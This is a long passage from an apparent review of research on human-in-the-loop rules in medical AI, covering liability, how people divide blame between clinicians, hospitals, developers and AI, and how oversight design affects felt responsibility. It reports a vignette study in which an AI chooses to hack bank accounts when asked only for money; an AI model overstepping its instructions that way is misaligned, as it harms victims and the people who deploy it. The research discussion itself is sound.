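If missing a bleed is 19 times as bad as a needless test (an invented ratio), this threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Now suppose that the AI has flagged the scan and that being wrong against its advice costs the radiologist an additional *d*, such as the damage from a lawsuit. The threshold falls to

*c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + d)*.

If *d* is 20 times the cost of a needless test, the new threshold is 1/40, or 2.5%. A radiologist who still puts the chance of a bleed at 4% after considering the flag should declare the scan clear, but will order the tests for self-protection.

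Besides the cost of those tests, useful information may go unused. The radiologist may have noticed something that the AI cannot take into account, such as a mark left by an old operation. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the extra penalty makes decisions depend less on such private information, which is the reason for involving both a doctor and an AI. They add that the penalty need not come from the law. People tend to feel a loss more keenly when they measure it against a reference point, and the AI's recommendation can serve as one, so doctors might defer too much even if nobody could sue them.

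The nurse in the triage case faces the reverse problem, because the software has reassured her. In the model, she will be too slow to move patients forward if others blame her more for a needless alarm when the software had advised waiting. Suppose this makes a needless alarm twice as bad for her. With the same invented ratio, her threshold rises from 1/20 to 2/21, so she would let a patient with a 9% chance of a heart attack wait. But no mock juror in these studies judged a clinician for being too cautious. Bernstein's results also suggest that agreeing with a reassuring AI is a weak defence, since 50.0% and 56.3% were not significantly different. These results give the nurse a strong reason to accept the ranking only if the jury would hear that the software almost never misses an emergency.

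The jury studies are therefore better evidence that radiologists will follow alarms they do not believe than that nurses will let patients die in the waiting room. Following a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary scan, but it can do more harm, for instance if a doctor withholds a clot-dissolving drug from a stroke patient who needs it. Deference is more dangerous in the chemotherapy studies, where a physician can be blamed less for giving a harmful dose that the AI recommended than for rejecting good advice.

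Juries also see a biased selection of disagreements between doctors and AI. In Krügel's study, participants gave slightly more credit to physicians who correctly overruled a wrong AI than to physicians who followed correct advice (5.37 against 5.09). But nobody sues over a correct diagnosis, so juries seldom hear about cases in which a doctor saved a patient by overruling the AI. They may instead hear about cases in which the doctor was wrong to overrule it, with the AI's flag in evidence.

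### How much doctors defer in order to protect themselves

One small experiment has tested whether keeping an AI's results in the patient's file affects radiologists. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and said whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that supposedly came from an AI but were chosen by a researcher, and 12 of these were wrong. Before one of these sessions, the researchers told them that the AI's results would not be saved in the patient's file. Before the other two, the researchers said the results would be saved, and in the last session the results also included a box around any suspicious area.

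Eight of the wrong results were false alarms. The radiologists recommended needless follow-up for 51.4% of these patients without AI, 80.5% when the AI's result would be deleted, and 86.0% when it would be kept. In the other four wrong results, the AI missed a cancer. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI, 26.7% when the AI's result would be deleted, and 33.0% when it would be kept, but the difference between the deleted and kept conditions was not statistically significant.

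The record accounts for 5.5 of the 34.6 percentage points by which false alarms misled the radiologists, or about a sixth. Most of their deference had some other cause, such as automation bias. Even that share is uncertain because the sample was small. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one of the six radiologists, who had not fully believed the cover story. The other five read eight scans each per session, so 5.5 points amounts to about two of 40 decisions. But the fear of a permanent record may be much stronger in a real clinic, since nobody in the experiment could be sued or lose a licence.

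*Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. It also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress, affecting over 52% of respondents. This does not show that these radiologists change their readings because of the AI.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI for detecting brain bleeds. Only two agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, whereas about half trusted it when it agreed with them. Only 18.5% thought that its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. People who distrust an AI this much are unlikely to adopt its opinions, so we should not assume that clinicians always give in. But distrust does not rule out deference,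 because a doctor who defers to protect herself believes that the AI is wrong and would also answer that she does not trust it.

Supporters of human approval might hope that doctors who know they alone will answer for the result will check it more carefully and defer less to the AI. Liu and Wu (2026) tested a similar idea in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, using an online simulation with 96 licensed physicians. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT, and could then revise their answers. One group had read beforehand that physicians bear full responsibility, and a second had read that physicians and AI share it equally. A third group received reminders of responsibility specifically when their diagnosis differed from the AI's. A control group received no such instruction.

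Physicians with full responsibility gave the correct final diagnosis in 59.6% of cases, about the same as the control group's 59.2%. Accuracy was lower, at 49.6%, when responsibility was shared equally, but this difference could have been due to chance. The group that received reminders at the moment of disagreement reached 71.7%. Assigning responsibility to the physician therefore had no measurable effect on accuracy by itself, but it mattered more when the physician was thinking about it.

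The results do not establish that the reminders encourage cross-checking and reduce automation bias, as Liu and Wu suggest. Physicians who received reminders also changed their answers to match the AI's more often than the control group did, and the paper does not report separate results for cases in which the AI was wrong. The cases came from a licensing examination, and if the AI was usually right about them, the reminders may have helped mainly by making physicians more likely to accept good advice. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because each group had only 24 physicians.

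### Making it safer to disagree

If the penalty for disagreeing with the AI does distort decisions, a hospital could try to reduce it through double reading, which made mock jurors much less likely to side against the radiologist but takes more time. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice must weigh that time against its legal risk. He also expects that a suitable order of work could improve diagnosis, which is plausible but needs separate evidence. In the experiment with heart sounds, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's classification did no better when the AI was wrong. Double reading could therefore help a hospital win more lawsuits without reducing the number of bleeds it misses.

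Disclosing the AI's error rates is cheaper, and juries need them anyway to judge whether a doctor was right to doubt a particular flag. But the rates have to come from patients like the one in the case. A false omission rate of 1% across all emergency patients would make the nurse's trust in the ranking look well founded, even if the software missed far more women whose heart attacks cause nausea but no chest pain.

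McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if doctors are reluctant to overrule a cautious recommendation, the AI should give it less often, and should give no recommendation when it is unsure. Withholding a recommendation gives the doctor less information, but lets her act on her own judgement without overruling the AI. In their model, it is best to do this in borderline cases, where the AI's recommendation is least useful. Designers would still need to ensure that clinicians do not take the absence of a recommendation as an all-clear.

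Record-keeping can make the problem better or worse. Insurers have reason to want a note whenever a physician rejects an AI's recommendation, and KevinMD lists what to write in such a note among the subjects of its interview with Anderson. A good note could help the doctor in court by showing that she considered the recommendation and had grounds for doubting it. But if she has to explain herself only when she disagrees, agreeing will be quicker, and on a busy shift that may influence her more than the small chance of a trial. A hospital that wants independent judgement could ask for a sentence of explanation in a random sample of all decisions, including those in which the doctor agreed with the AI. The explanations would also show how often doctors had thought about the case before agreeing.

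## How blame shifts as the AI is given more authority

The doctors in those experiments always had the final say. A hospital could give the software more authority by letting it place patients in the queue while the nurse watches, or by letting it run the queue without a nurse. In the most direct test, people held the nurse almost equally responsible whether she approved the software's decisions or only watched, and their judgments changed clearly only when she was absent.

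### Approving, watching and being absent

*In the loop, out of sync*, a study for a 2026 conference, used a case very close to the triage example. A hospital's AI system misclassifies an incoming patient, who dies a preventable death. Each of the 260 participants read one of three versions, with the nurse in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. They then rated the moral responsibility of the AI, the nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it.

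Participants rated the AI effectively the same in all three versions. Whether the nurse was in or on the loop also made very little difference to how they rated her, the IT staff or the board. When she was out of the loop, all three ratings differed sharply from those in the other versions, by more than 1.39 standard deviations for the nurse and more than 0.73 for the IT staff and the board. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.39 means that if we picked one participant at random from each group, the one from the group with the higher average would rate the nurse higher about five times in six. With a gap of 0.73, this would happen about seven times in ten.

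The study's abstract gives the size of these differences but does not state their direction. The nurse's rating presumably fell, since it would be strange to hold her more responsible for a ranking she had no part in than for one she approved. The ratings of the IT staff and the board probably rose, though this is less certain because people might have thought that nobody was very responsible for an error that no human saw.

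The similarity between approving and watching is also somewhat uncertain. Fewer than 90 people read each version, so a difference of 0.4 standard deviations could easily have gone unnoticed. But a second experiment with 520 people showed the same general pattern, so any difference is probably small.

If the purpose of human-in-the-loop rules is to ensure that the public will hold somebody responsible, a nurse who watches the queue serves that purpose about as well as one who approves each ranking, and she delays fewer patients. A weaker rule would then be enough, such as the oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

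Whether the equal ratings are fair depends on how much time and information the nurse has in each role. If she has the same amount in both, leaving the woman at the back of the queue is about as bad as confirming her place there. But a nurse who is watching often has less of each. A nurse who approves 200 rankings a shift has each one on her screen for at least a moment, whereas a nurse who watches a list of 60 waiting patients may never look at the woman's entry. A hospital that moved a nurse from approving to watching could therefore reduce her control without reducing how much the public blames her.

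Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, also found little difference between the two roles, this time among people who made the decisions themselves. Their 428 participants operated simulated drones. Some shot down a terrorist's drone where it would kill the fewest bystanders, and others delivered gas masks where they would save the most people. Participants had 30 seconds to choose among three locations, such as one with an 83% chance of killing 34 people and one with a 51% chance of killing 87. Everyone worked with a human expert in one mission and an AI in the other. For half of the participants, the expert or AI gave advice. For the rest, it chose a location and they could veto the choice.

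After each mission, participants rated each party's moral responsibility for the collateral damage from 1 to 7. Whether the expert advised or decided had no significant effect on their ratings of themselves, the human expert, the AI or its seller. It did have a statistically significant effect on the programmer's rating, but the averages were 3.69 when the AI advised and 3.70 when it decided, and the effect varied with the type of mission and the order in which the experts appeared.

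The experiment may understate how much the role matters. The researchers told participants in every condition that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome. The two roles were also nearly the same in practice, because participants saw the same information for the same 30 seconds and could always change the result. Depending on the decision, between 38% and 55% of them departed from what the expert had recommended or chosen. A nurse who watches a queue for a whole shift and steps in once a week is also on the loop, but her position is very different from theirs.

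Whether the expert was human did matter. The human expert scored 4.39 for responsibility and the AI 2.64, while the AI's programmer scored 3.69 and its seller 3.81. The German survey about breast tumours had similar results.

### How a human's presence protects the manufacturer

Research on car accidents supports the guess that the IT staff and the board receive more blame when no nurse is involved. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes cars with a main driver and a second driver who can take over, each either a human or a machine. In one kind of accident, the main driver fails to avoid a pedestrian, the second driver fails to step in, and the pedestrian dies. The triage case has the same structure when the software ranks the woman too low and the nurse does not correct it.

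Participants gave the machine side an average rating of 75.56 when the car was fully autonomous. The rating fell to 59.50 when the machine drove and a human was supposed to monitor it, although the machine had made the same mistake. It was 48.51 when the human drove and the machine monitored. In these shared cars, people blamed the human more than the machine. They did not think the machine was less competent, so low expectations cannot explain the difference. When only one of the two drivers made a mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine.

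This fall may not conflict with the triage study, where the AI's rating stayed level. Awad and colleagues averaged the ratings of the car and the company that made it, as well as ratings of blame and causal responsibility, so the company may account for much of the fall. If so, both studies show that having a human in or on the loop shifts responsibility away from the organisations behind the machine.

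Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, also found that more blame for one party meant less for the other, but in their experiments this worked equally in both directions. Blame depended on who had violated a norm, and humans and machines that did so received similar blame. This fits the car accidents with a single mistake better than those with two. The difference may come from how autonomous the machine seems. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people shift responsibility to the humans in a mixed team because they see the AI as constrained by the role the team has given it. On this account, the nurse's presence makes the software look like her tool, even if it would rank patients the same way without her.

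Awad and colleagues conclude that if jurors blame the machine less whenever a human has also made a mistake, lawsuits will put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix it, and legislators may have to set safety standards directly. They point to the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016, after which the press repeated an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a film. One accident is weak evidence of a general pattern, and the reduction in blame disappeared in an experiment where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. But the worry also applies to hospitals. A nurse added to the process may catch errors, but her presence also gives the hospital board some protection from public blame when she misses one.

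The triage experiments in *Blaming Humans and Machines* give an idea of what a board faces without her, since the software ranks waiting patients and no member of staff approves the ranking. In the larger experiment, 538 people rated how responsible each party was for ensuring that the ranking was correct, on a scale from 0 to 6. The hospital scored 4.93, the developer 4.33 and the AI 3.27. People therefore still assigned responsibility when no human had approved the decision, and they assigned the most to the hospital, whose managers had decided to use the software.

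In the same experiment, the patient's death raised blame for the hospital by about 0.6 standard deviations, for the AI by about 0.4 and for the developer by slightly less. The software gave the patient the same low priority whether or not the patient died waiting. The extra blame may reflect moral luck, but it may also have arisen because participants who read that the patient only needed medication thought the ranking was right. To isolate luck, an experiment would need two patients with the same heart condition, one of whom happened to survive the wait.

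### Whether the quality of control matters to people

The second experiment in *In the loop, out of sync* again varied whether the nurse was in the loop, and also varied whether the arrangement met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. Whether it met these conditions had no measurable effect on ratings of the AI or the nurse, but did affect ratings of the IT staff and the board. According to the abstract, design failures therefore shift blame up the chain of decision-making. The effects are fairly small, although the abstract describes them as pronounced. On the scale used for the first experiment, they were about 0.3 standard deviations for the IT staff and 0.4 for the board, compared with more than 0.73 for taking the nurse out of the loop.

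Participants were right to blame the IT staff and the board more when nobody understood the system, because those are the people who can make sure that somebody does. The nurse's unchanged rating is harder to defend, because a nurse has a better excuse if nobody has told them about the software's weaknesses.

Participants may have had a reason for ignoring this. The tracing condition requires someone to understand the system, but not necessarily the nurse. She could be equally ignorant of the software whether or not its designers understood it. Participants may also have taken "moral responsibility" to mean that the job was hers, as the German participants seem to have done with the physician. A better test would keep the system the same and vary only what the nurse knew, saw and had time to do.

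Drivers of partly automated cars get similar treatment. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes an experiment in which participants mainly blamed the driver for crashes, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid them. The researchers call this mismatch a *culpability gap*. It is nearly the opposite of a responsibility gap, because too much blame goes to one person. If people judge nurses in the same way, explaining automation bias to a jury may help a nurse less than her lawyers hope.

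### Why the AI's own rating hardly moves

The triage software received the same blame rating in every version, although people usually blame a human more when she has more freedom to decide. *Blaming Humans and Machines* suggests that people bring a fixed view about machines to the case. The researchers sorted participants' written explanations from all three studies. Some participants wrote that the AI was to blame because it had made the judgement, and others that nobody can blame software. After allowing for other factors, the belief that a machine can be to blame was associated with 1.8 more points of blame for the AI on a seven-point scale, and rejecting that belief with 1.4 fewer. A statistical model accounted for 44% of the variation in blame for the AI when it included these and similar attitudes, and about 3% when it did not.

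The result is partly circular, because participants wrote the explanations to justify the ratings they had just given. Someone who gave the AI six points is unlikely to write that software cannot be blamed. Still, the result fits the finding that the outcome and the fairness of the ranking affected blame for the AI much less than blame for the humans involved.

In the 538-person experiment, the researchers also tried to vary how autonomous the AI seemed by telling some participants that it had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This description concerned how the AI came to rank patients, not whether a nurse could overrule it. It also didn't change participants' view of the developer's control as intended, so the researchers dropped the comparison. The experiment is therefore no evidence that authority is irrelevant to blame.

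People can blame an AI much more when it chooses how to pursue a goal. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. When a user had told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the AI's blame at 47 out of 100 and the user's at 87. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen hacking, the AI's rating rose to 74 and the user's fell to 50. When the AI had also chosen the goal, the ratings were almost the same, at 73 and 49.

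This can explain why the ratings stayed level in the triage study. The software works out the ranking in every version, and the only difference is whether the nurse approves it, watches it or is absent. People apparently care whether a machine selected the harmful option, but once it has, they care much less about who could have stopped it. However, hacking a bank is also an obvious wrong, while a mistaken ranking is an error in a necessary task, so people may judge the two differently.

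When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had ignored or skipped security tests, blame ratings for the user fell while those for the AI stayed much the same. People seem to divide blame among the humans and judge the machine separately. But the way the machine is described can still affect how much people blame the humans. In the version where the AI chose to hack, describing it as a language model that directs a separate tool lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. A hospital whose triage system has several AI components might also be blamed less for an accident, simply because its account of the accident has more parts.

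### When a human advises and a machine decides

Exchanging the roles can also give the AI more authority. The nurse examines the woman and enters an impression, and the software then makes the final ranking. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement for a decision about life support in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, as part of eight experiments with 5,837 people in total.

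The story takes place in 2051. A man called Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. An adviser reports that he will probably never regain consciousness and recommends turning off his ventilator. The adviser cannot make the decision, so a second physician re-evaluates the recommendation and decides. In the third study, the adviser was either a senior physician or an AI, and the decider was either a junior physician or a robot, which gave four possible teams. Each of the 1,154 participants judged both the decision to turn off the ventilator and the decision to keep it on. They rated six statements from 1 to 7, including one that the physician who carried out the decision did what was right.

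Approval of turning off the ventilator was highest when both adviser and decider were human and lowest when both were machines, with an estimated trend of 0.63 points. Approval of keeping the ventilator on was the same for every team. The adviser and the decider each affected approval, but their effects did not interact significantly. Pairing a human adviser with a machine decider does not seem to provoke any special objection.

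Two smaller studies, in Finnish and in English, compared a fully human team with a fully automated one and with a human physician advised by an AI. People approved clearly less of turning off the ventilator when the team included an AI, even if a physician had the final say. That physician had the same authority as one advised by a human colleague, and had also re-evaluated the advice. Supporters of human-in-the-loop rules sometimes expect a human decision-maker to make automated advice acceptable to the public, but in these studies this worked only in part.

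All these ratings measure approval, not responsibility. One person may think it was wrong for a robot to turn off the ventilator but hold the hospital fully responsible for allowing it. Another may approve of a physician's decision to turn it off and still think she must answer to the family for it. Nothing in the story suggests a mistake, so there may also be nobody to blame. The results show which arrangements people object to before anything has gone wrong, but not whom they would blame after a wrong prognosis.

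The other studies suggest that some of the objection comes from doubts about the machine's ability. When the story described both a robot and a human physician as highly competent, participants approved equally of their decisions to turn off the ventilator. But they approved of the robot 0.47 points less than the human for keeping the ventilator on, so the gap had moved from one decision to the other. In a study that included only AI decision-makers, people slightly preferred a system that could explain its method, and about 12 percentage points of extra accuracy made up for the lack of an explanation. As far as public approval is concerned, both results give some support to the American Medical Association's principle that AI should earn clinical authority through evidence.

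Laakasuo and colleagues also suggest that people may accept a machine's decision more readily if a conscious patient has asked for it. In a study with 830 participants, a dying patient who could not breathe properly asked to be allowed to die. Overall, people approved of a human more than a robot by 0.43 points. When the physician withdrew a respirator, the difference was 0.29 points in the same direction but not significant, with a margin of error from −0.11 to 0.70. The overall difference is well within that range, so the evidence that the patient's request matters is weak. The researchers call all their studies exploratory because none of their hypotheses held up consistently.

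The closest evidence on blame in the reversed case comes from outside medicine. Laakasuo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Malle and others in which either a human pilot or an autonomous drone is instructed to launch a missile that could harm bystanders. People blamed the pilot more for disobeying than for obeying, but they blamed the drone equally for both. If people judge medical software the same way, they will blame it about equally whether it follows a nurse's advice or overrules her.

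Carro and Lagnado exchanged the roles directly. The table gives the average blame out of 100 in their bank-hacking cases.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

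A human who carries out an AI's order receives almost twice as much blame as an AI that carries out a human's order (87 against 47). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as free to refuse. This is reasonable for bank robbery, since anyone who hacks an account on a chatbot's orders knows that it is a crime. But people might not blame a nurse as heavily for sending the woman to the waiting room on the software's orders, because the nurse might not know that the order was wrong.

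In the reversed arrangement, the nurse has a different excuse if her own impression was correct. Suppose she enters that the woman may be having a heart attack, and the software still ranks the woman last. The nurse knew what mattered but had no control over the ranking, so she is not to blame for it. She might still be to blame for the death if she could have called a doctor and did not. The managers are more obvious candidates for blame, because they gave the final decision to software that could discard a correct warning. That choice needs the same kind of justification as forbidding overrides.

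Outside experiments, people may disagree about whether an AI advised on a decision or made it. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a class action that families of dead patients filed in 2023 against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Physicians had approved care for these patients after a hospital stay. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict then denied it, and that the company knew the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision.

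The families say that a machine made the decisions and humans advised, while the company says the reverse. A human-review rule such as Texas's would settle who had formal authority, but not whether the reviewers ever departed from the tool's answer, which matters more for judging them. The experiments suggest that the company could benefit from its account, since people tend to shift blame toward a human who took part. That benefit is limited here because the reviewers worked on the company's behalf.

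Killoran and Park argue that AI systems cannot be morally responsible but that institutions can learn from the public's tendency to blame AI. A complaint such as "I couldn't change what it decided" may indicate that authority has passed from people to the system, regardless of the official policy. Hospitals could apply this idea to their own staff. If nurses who officially have the final say keep reporting that the software overrules them, managers should check whether the override works and what happens to nurses who use it. The complaint alone is weak evidence, since a nurse who simply followed a bad ranking has a reason to say she had no choice.

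### A machine that decides while a person presses the button

An automated external defibrillator makes a life-and-death medical decision, and some models leave the act to a human. When somebody collapses, a bystander sticks two pads to the person's chest, and the device analyses the heart's rhythm to determine whether an electric shock could restore a normal one. If it could, a semi-automatic model tells the bystander to make sure that nobody is touching the patient and to press a button, while a fully automatic model gives a warning and delivers the shock itself. Otherwise, the device delivers no shock and the bystander continues with chest compressions. This does not require a learning system, so Matthias's worry about unpredictable machines largely does not apply.

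The bystander who presses the button counts as in the loop under some definitions. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which classifies AI incidents using levels from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), applies this label to any output that a person "approved or executed case by case" before it took effect. But the bystander cannot read a heart rhythm, and using the device does not normally require it. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, she does trivial monitoring, because she can only allow or prevent the shock.

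When the device withholds a shock, the same bystander is out of the loop, because she has no button to deliver one and nobody else reviews the decision. A needless shock therefore happens only if a person delivers it, but a shock can be wrongly withheld without any human involvement, even though the patient may die as a result.

The bystander would not deserve blame for either mistake. She lacked the knowledge to question either decision, and she had no power to overrule a decision not to shock. The manufacturer may be to blame if the analysis was defective, and the building's owner may be if nobody had replaced a dead battery. The bystander could still be at fault for her own actions, such as pressing the button while somebody was holding the patient's hand.

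None of these experiments tested how the public would judge a bystander who uses a defibrillator. The triage study suggests that it would matter little whether she pressed the button or a fully automatic model delivered the shock. It also suggests that people might hold her responsible for more than she could control, since the nurse's rating did not depend on the quality of the system. But people would probably be more lenient with a bystander, because she is a volunteer, while a nurse has a professional duty to the patient. The life-support studies also give reason to expect leniency, because people objected to machines mainly when the decision was to let a patient die, and a defibrillator is meant to keep the patient alive.

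Before pressing the defibrillator's button, the bystander checks whether anyone is touching the patient, which she can do better than the device. She doesn't have to vouch for the device's analysis, whereas a triage nurse who presses "confirm" has to vouch for a ranking she may be unable to assess. Chiodo and colleagues' involved interactions are closer to the defibrillator's division of labour, because the nurse reports what she can see and hear and the software uses her report to rank the patient.

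A bystander doesn't need to be able to order a shock against the device's advice, because she cannot tell when one is needed. Unlike the bystander, an experienced nurse sometimes knows that a patient is in danger when the software has ranked her last. The nurse should therefore still be able to move that patient forward, even if she no longer has to approve the ranking of everyone else.

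## Whether the person in the loop feels responsible

The family and a jury judge the nurse after the woman has died, but the nurse's own sense of responsibility can affect the woman's care while the ranking is still on her screen. If she does not feel then that the outcome depends on her, she may not read the symptoms, even if hospital policy names her as the responsible person.

Feeling responsible also affects how a nurse responds to a patient's death. A nurse who feels some responsibility may be more willing to face the family, report a fault in the software and change how she works. One who feels too much may lose her confidence, or leave nursing, over an error that nobody in her place could have caught. Ideally, she would feel about as responsible as her control and knowledge justify.

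Research on obedience gives some reason to expect that working in a loop weakens a person's feeling of responsibility. Psychologists use the term *sense of agency* for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. People who follow orders to harm others tend to feel less responsible, according to *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, add that splitting an operation among people in a hierarchy spreads responsibility among them and can reduce their restraint. This research concerns people who knowingly hurt someone, for example with painful shocks, whereas a triage nurse is trying to help. But her work is also split among the developer, the managers, the software and herself.

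### Supervising a drone with six options or one

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on this question. In it, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone online. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of the drone flying by itself. Thirty seconds into each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, a broken propeller or an obstacle, and an alert sounded. When the video ended, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, or to reject them all.

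One group could select any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In each of the first nine flights, one action would save the drone, and the AI never removed it, so participants with a single option could succeed by pressing the only button that worked. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

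People with a single option felt clearly less responsible than people in each of the other groups. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference. Participants' views on whether they had caused the crash and could have foreseen and understood it followed a similar pattern. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that people with one option also felt less autonomous than everyone else. They found the task less meaningful than people with two or six options did, though they were no less motivated.

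It is unclear whether participants who felt less responsible shifted responsibility to the AI or thought that nobody was very responsible. Ratings of the AI's developer did not differ between the groups. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI did not differ either, but the results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six, without stating which group rated the AI as more responsible.

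Accuracy in the first nine flights improved only for the group with one option, which also decided faster. Removing four of the five wrong answers did not significantly help the group with two options. *Give Me a Choice* provides a likely explanation, which is that the researchers kept the wrong actions people in an earlier study had chosen most often, so the AI mainly removed mistakes that few people would have made. Similarly, triage software would help a nurse little if it stopped her from sending a heart patient to the maternity ward but left her to choose between "urgent" and "can wait".

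According to Faas and colleagues, restricting what a supervisor can do may make the system safer, but it may also undermine the responsibility that was a reason for having a supervisor. In their experiment, the only restriction that improved accuracy was also the only one that reduced felt responsibility. Under that restriction, people could contribute only by clicking promptly, and the drone would have done at least as well in those nine flights if the AI had acted alone. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether the law should require human oversight in such cases.

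Faas and colleagues also warn that designers might try to escape the dilemma with *pseudo-choices*, which let a person choose but give her no real way to prevent harm. They cite Sterz and others, who argue that oversight based on pseudo-choices is ineffective and should not satisfy laws such as the EU AI Act. Faas and colleagues believe their own results support this view, because participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice.

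The tenth flight is more worrying. Nothing could have saved the drone, so participants with six options had no more power to prevent the crash than those with one, even if they did not realise it. People with several options still felt more responsible, so the feeling seems to have depended on how much choice they appeared to have. Participants with a single option could also reject it, and this apparent choice did not produce the same feeling. But they rejected the option in only about 3% of their decisions, so few of them can have seen doing so as a serious alternative.

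A hospital could exploit the same effect, deliberately or not. Suppose the triage screen offers the nurse two buttons, "confirm" and "send home". She would never send home a woman with nausea and discomfort in her arm, so she confirms. After the woman dies, the nurse remembers having chosen. She would feel responsible, but the woman would have been no safer than if the software had run the queue alone.

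The experiment also cannot show whether people who felt more responsible watched the drone more closely, because participants gave their ratings after the last crash. Having to explain each decision in writing may have kept every group more attentive than usual. And a participant could agree that she "was responsible for the crash" because she pressed the last button, without thinking she deserved blame.

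### What carries over from drones to patients

A triage nurse with fifteen seconds per ranking is under similar time pressure to the drone supervisors, and she too relies on a system that is nearly always right. If her screen only lets her confirm, she is in much the same position as a participant with one option. She may well also come to feel that the outcome had little to do with her.

But no one was hurt when the simulated drone crashed, and the participants had no professional duty to anyone. A nurse has seen the woman's face, and her training taught her that patients are her responsibility. She might feel responsible for the death however few buttons she had. On the other hand, the drone supervisors made only ten decisions and learned the result of each one immediately. After thousands of confirmations with no news of what happened to the patients, a nurse might feel less responsible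 than the supervisors did.

Professionals who lose control of a decision may still care about it. *Give Me a Choice* mentions a case study by Strich and others of loan officers whose main task had become entering information into an AI system and telling applicants its decisions. Some began to manipulate the information to influence the decisions again. A nurse who is sure that the software is wrong could do the same by recording chest pain that the patient does not have. This might save the patient, but it would also falsify the patient's medical record and hide the software's fault from later reviewers.

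People may even take more responsibility when they work with an AI than with a colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports three experiments in which participants imagined processing bank loans with an AI or a human colleague. The bank then found that their team had discriminated against applicants or lent people more than they could repay. Nothing indicated who had made the mistake. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (the teammate was responsible) to 100 (the participant was). In the first experiment, they put their own share at 47.8 with an AI and 40.8 with a colleague. The gap was about ten points in the other two experiments.

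These results are compatible with the drone experiment, because the loan experiments varied the partner and the drone experiment varied how much choice the person had. In another loan experiment, participants judged someone else and considered that person more autonomous when the teammate was an AI. That perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the extra responsibility they assigned to the person. A person may therefore feel more responsible when working with a machine that seems to be her tool, and less responsible when the machine controls what she can do. The slider also made participants divide responsibility between themselves and the AI, so they could not say that both were fully responsible or that neither was.

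In an earlier experiment by Leib and others, cited in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, however, people who received advice felt that they shared responsibility to the same extent whether the advice came from a human or an AI. Triage software that ranks patients for a nurse to confirm is arguably closer to an adviser than to a teammate, so the loan experiments may overstate how responsible the nurse would feel.

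### What doctors say about it

For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in south-western Germany between March and June 2026. Fifteen of them used AI at least several times a week, mostly ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service. They used it to check for missed diagnoses or to confirm what they already thought. One said that a hospital doctor can call a senior physician, whereas a doctor alone in a practice is more inclined to ask an AI.

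Eleven of the trainees said that the doctor remains responsible and cannot delegate that responsibility to an AI. They did not accept "The LLM said so" as a justification for a decision. Yet trainees also described relief, because the AI gave them an outside perspective that could make a decision feel easier, even though they were as responsible for it as before. Seven warned that doctors might come to feel less responsible or leave decisions to the AI. Several thought this gap between felt and actual responsibility could mislead doctors.

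Five of the seven were also among the eleven. A doctor can sincerely believe that the decision is hers and still feel that the AI has reduced the burden. So asking clinicians whether they accept responsibility, as hospitals do in policies and training, may reveal little about how they feel when making a decision on a busy day.

A doctor who is relieved to have checked for a rare disease may think more clearly about the patient. But nine trainees also mentioned false security, which one said can arise when the AI comes up with the same idea as the doctor. If both have made the same mistake, the doctor worries less about a case she should look at again.

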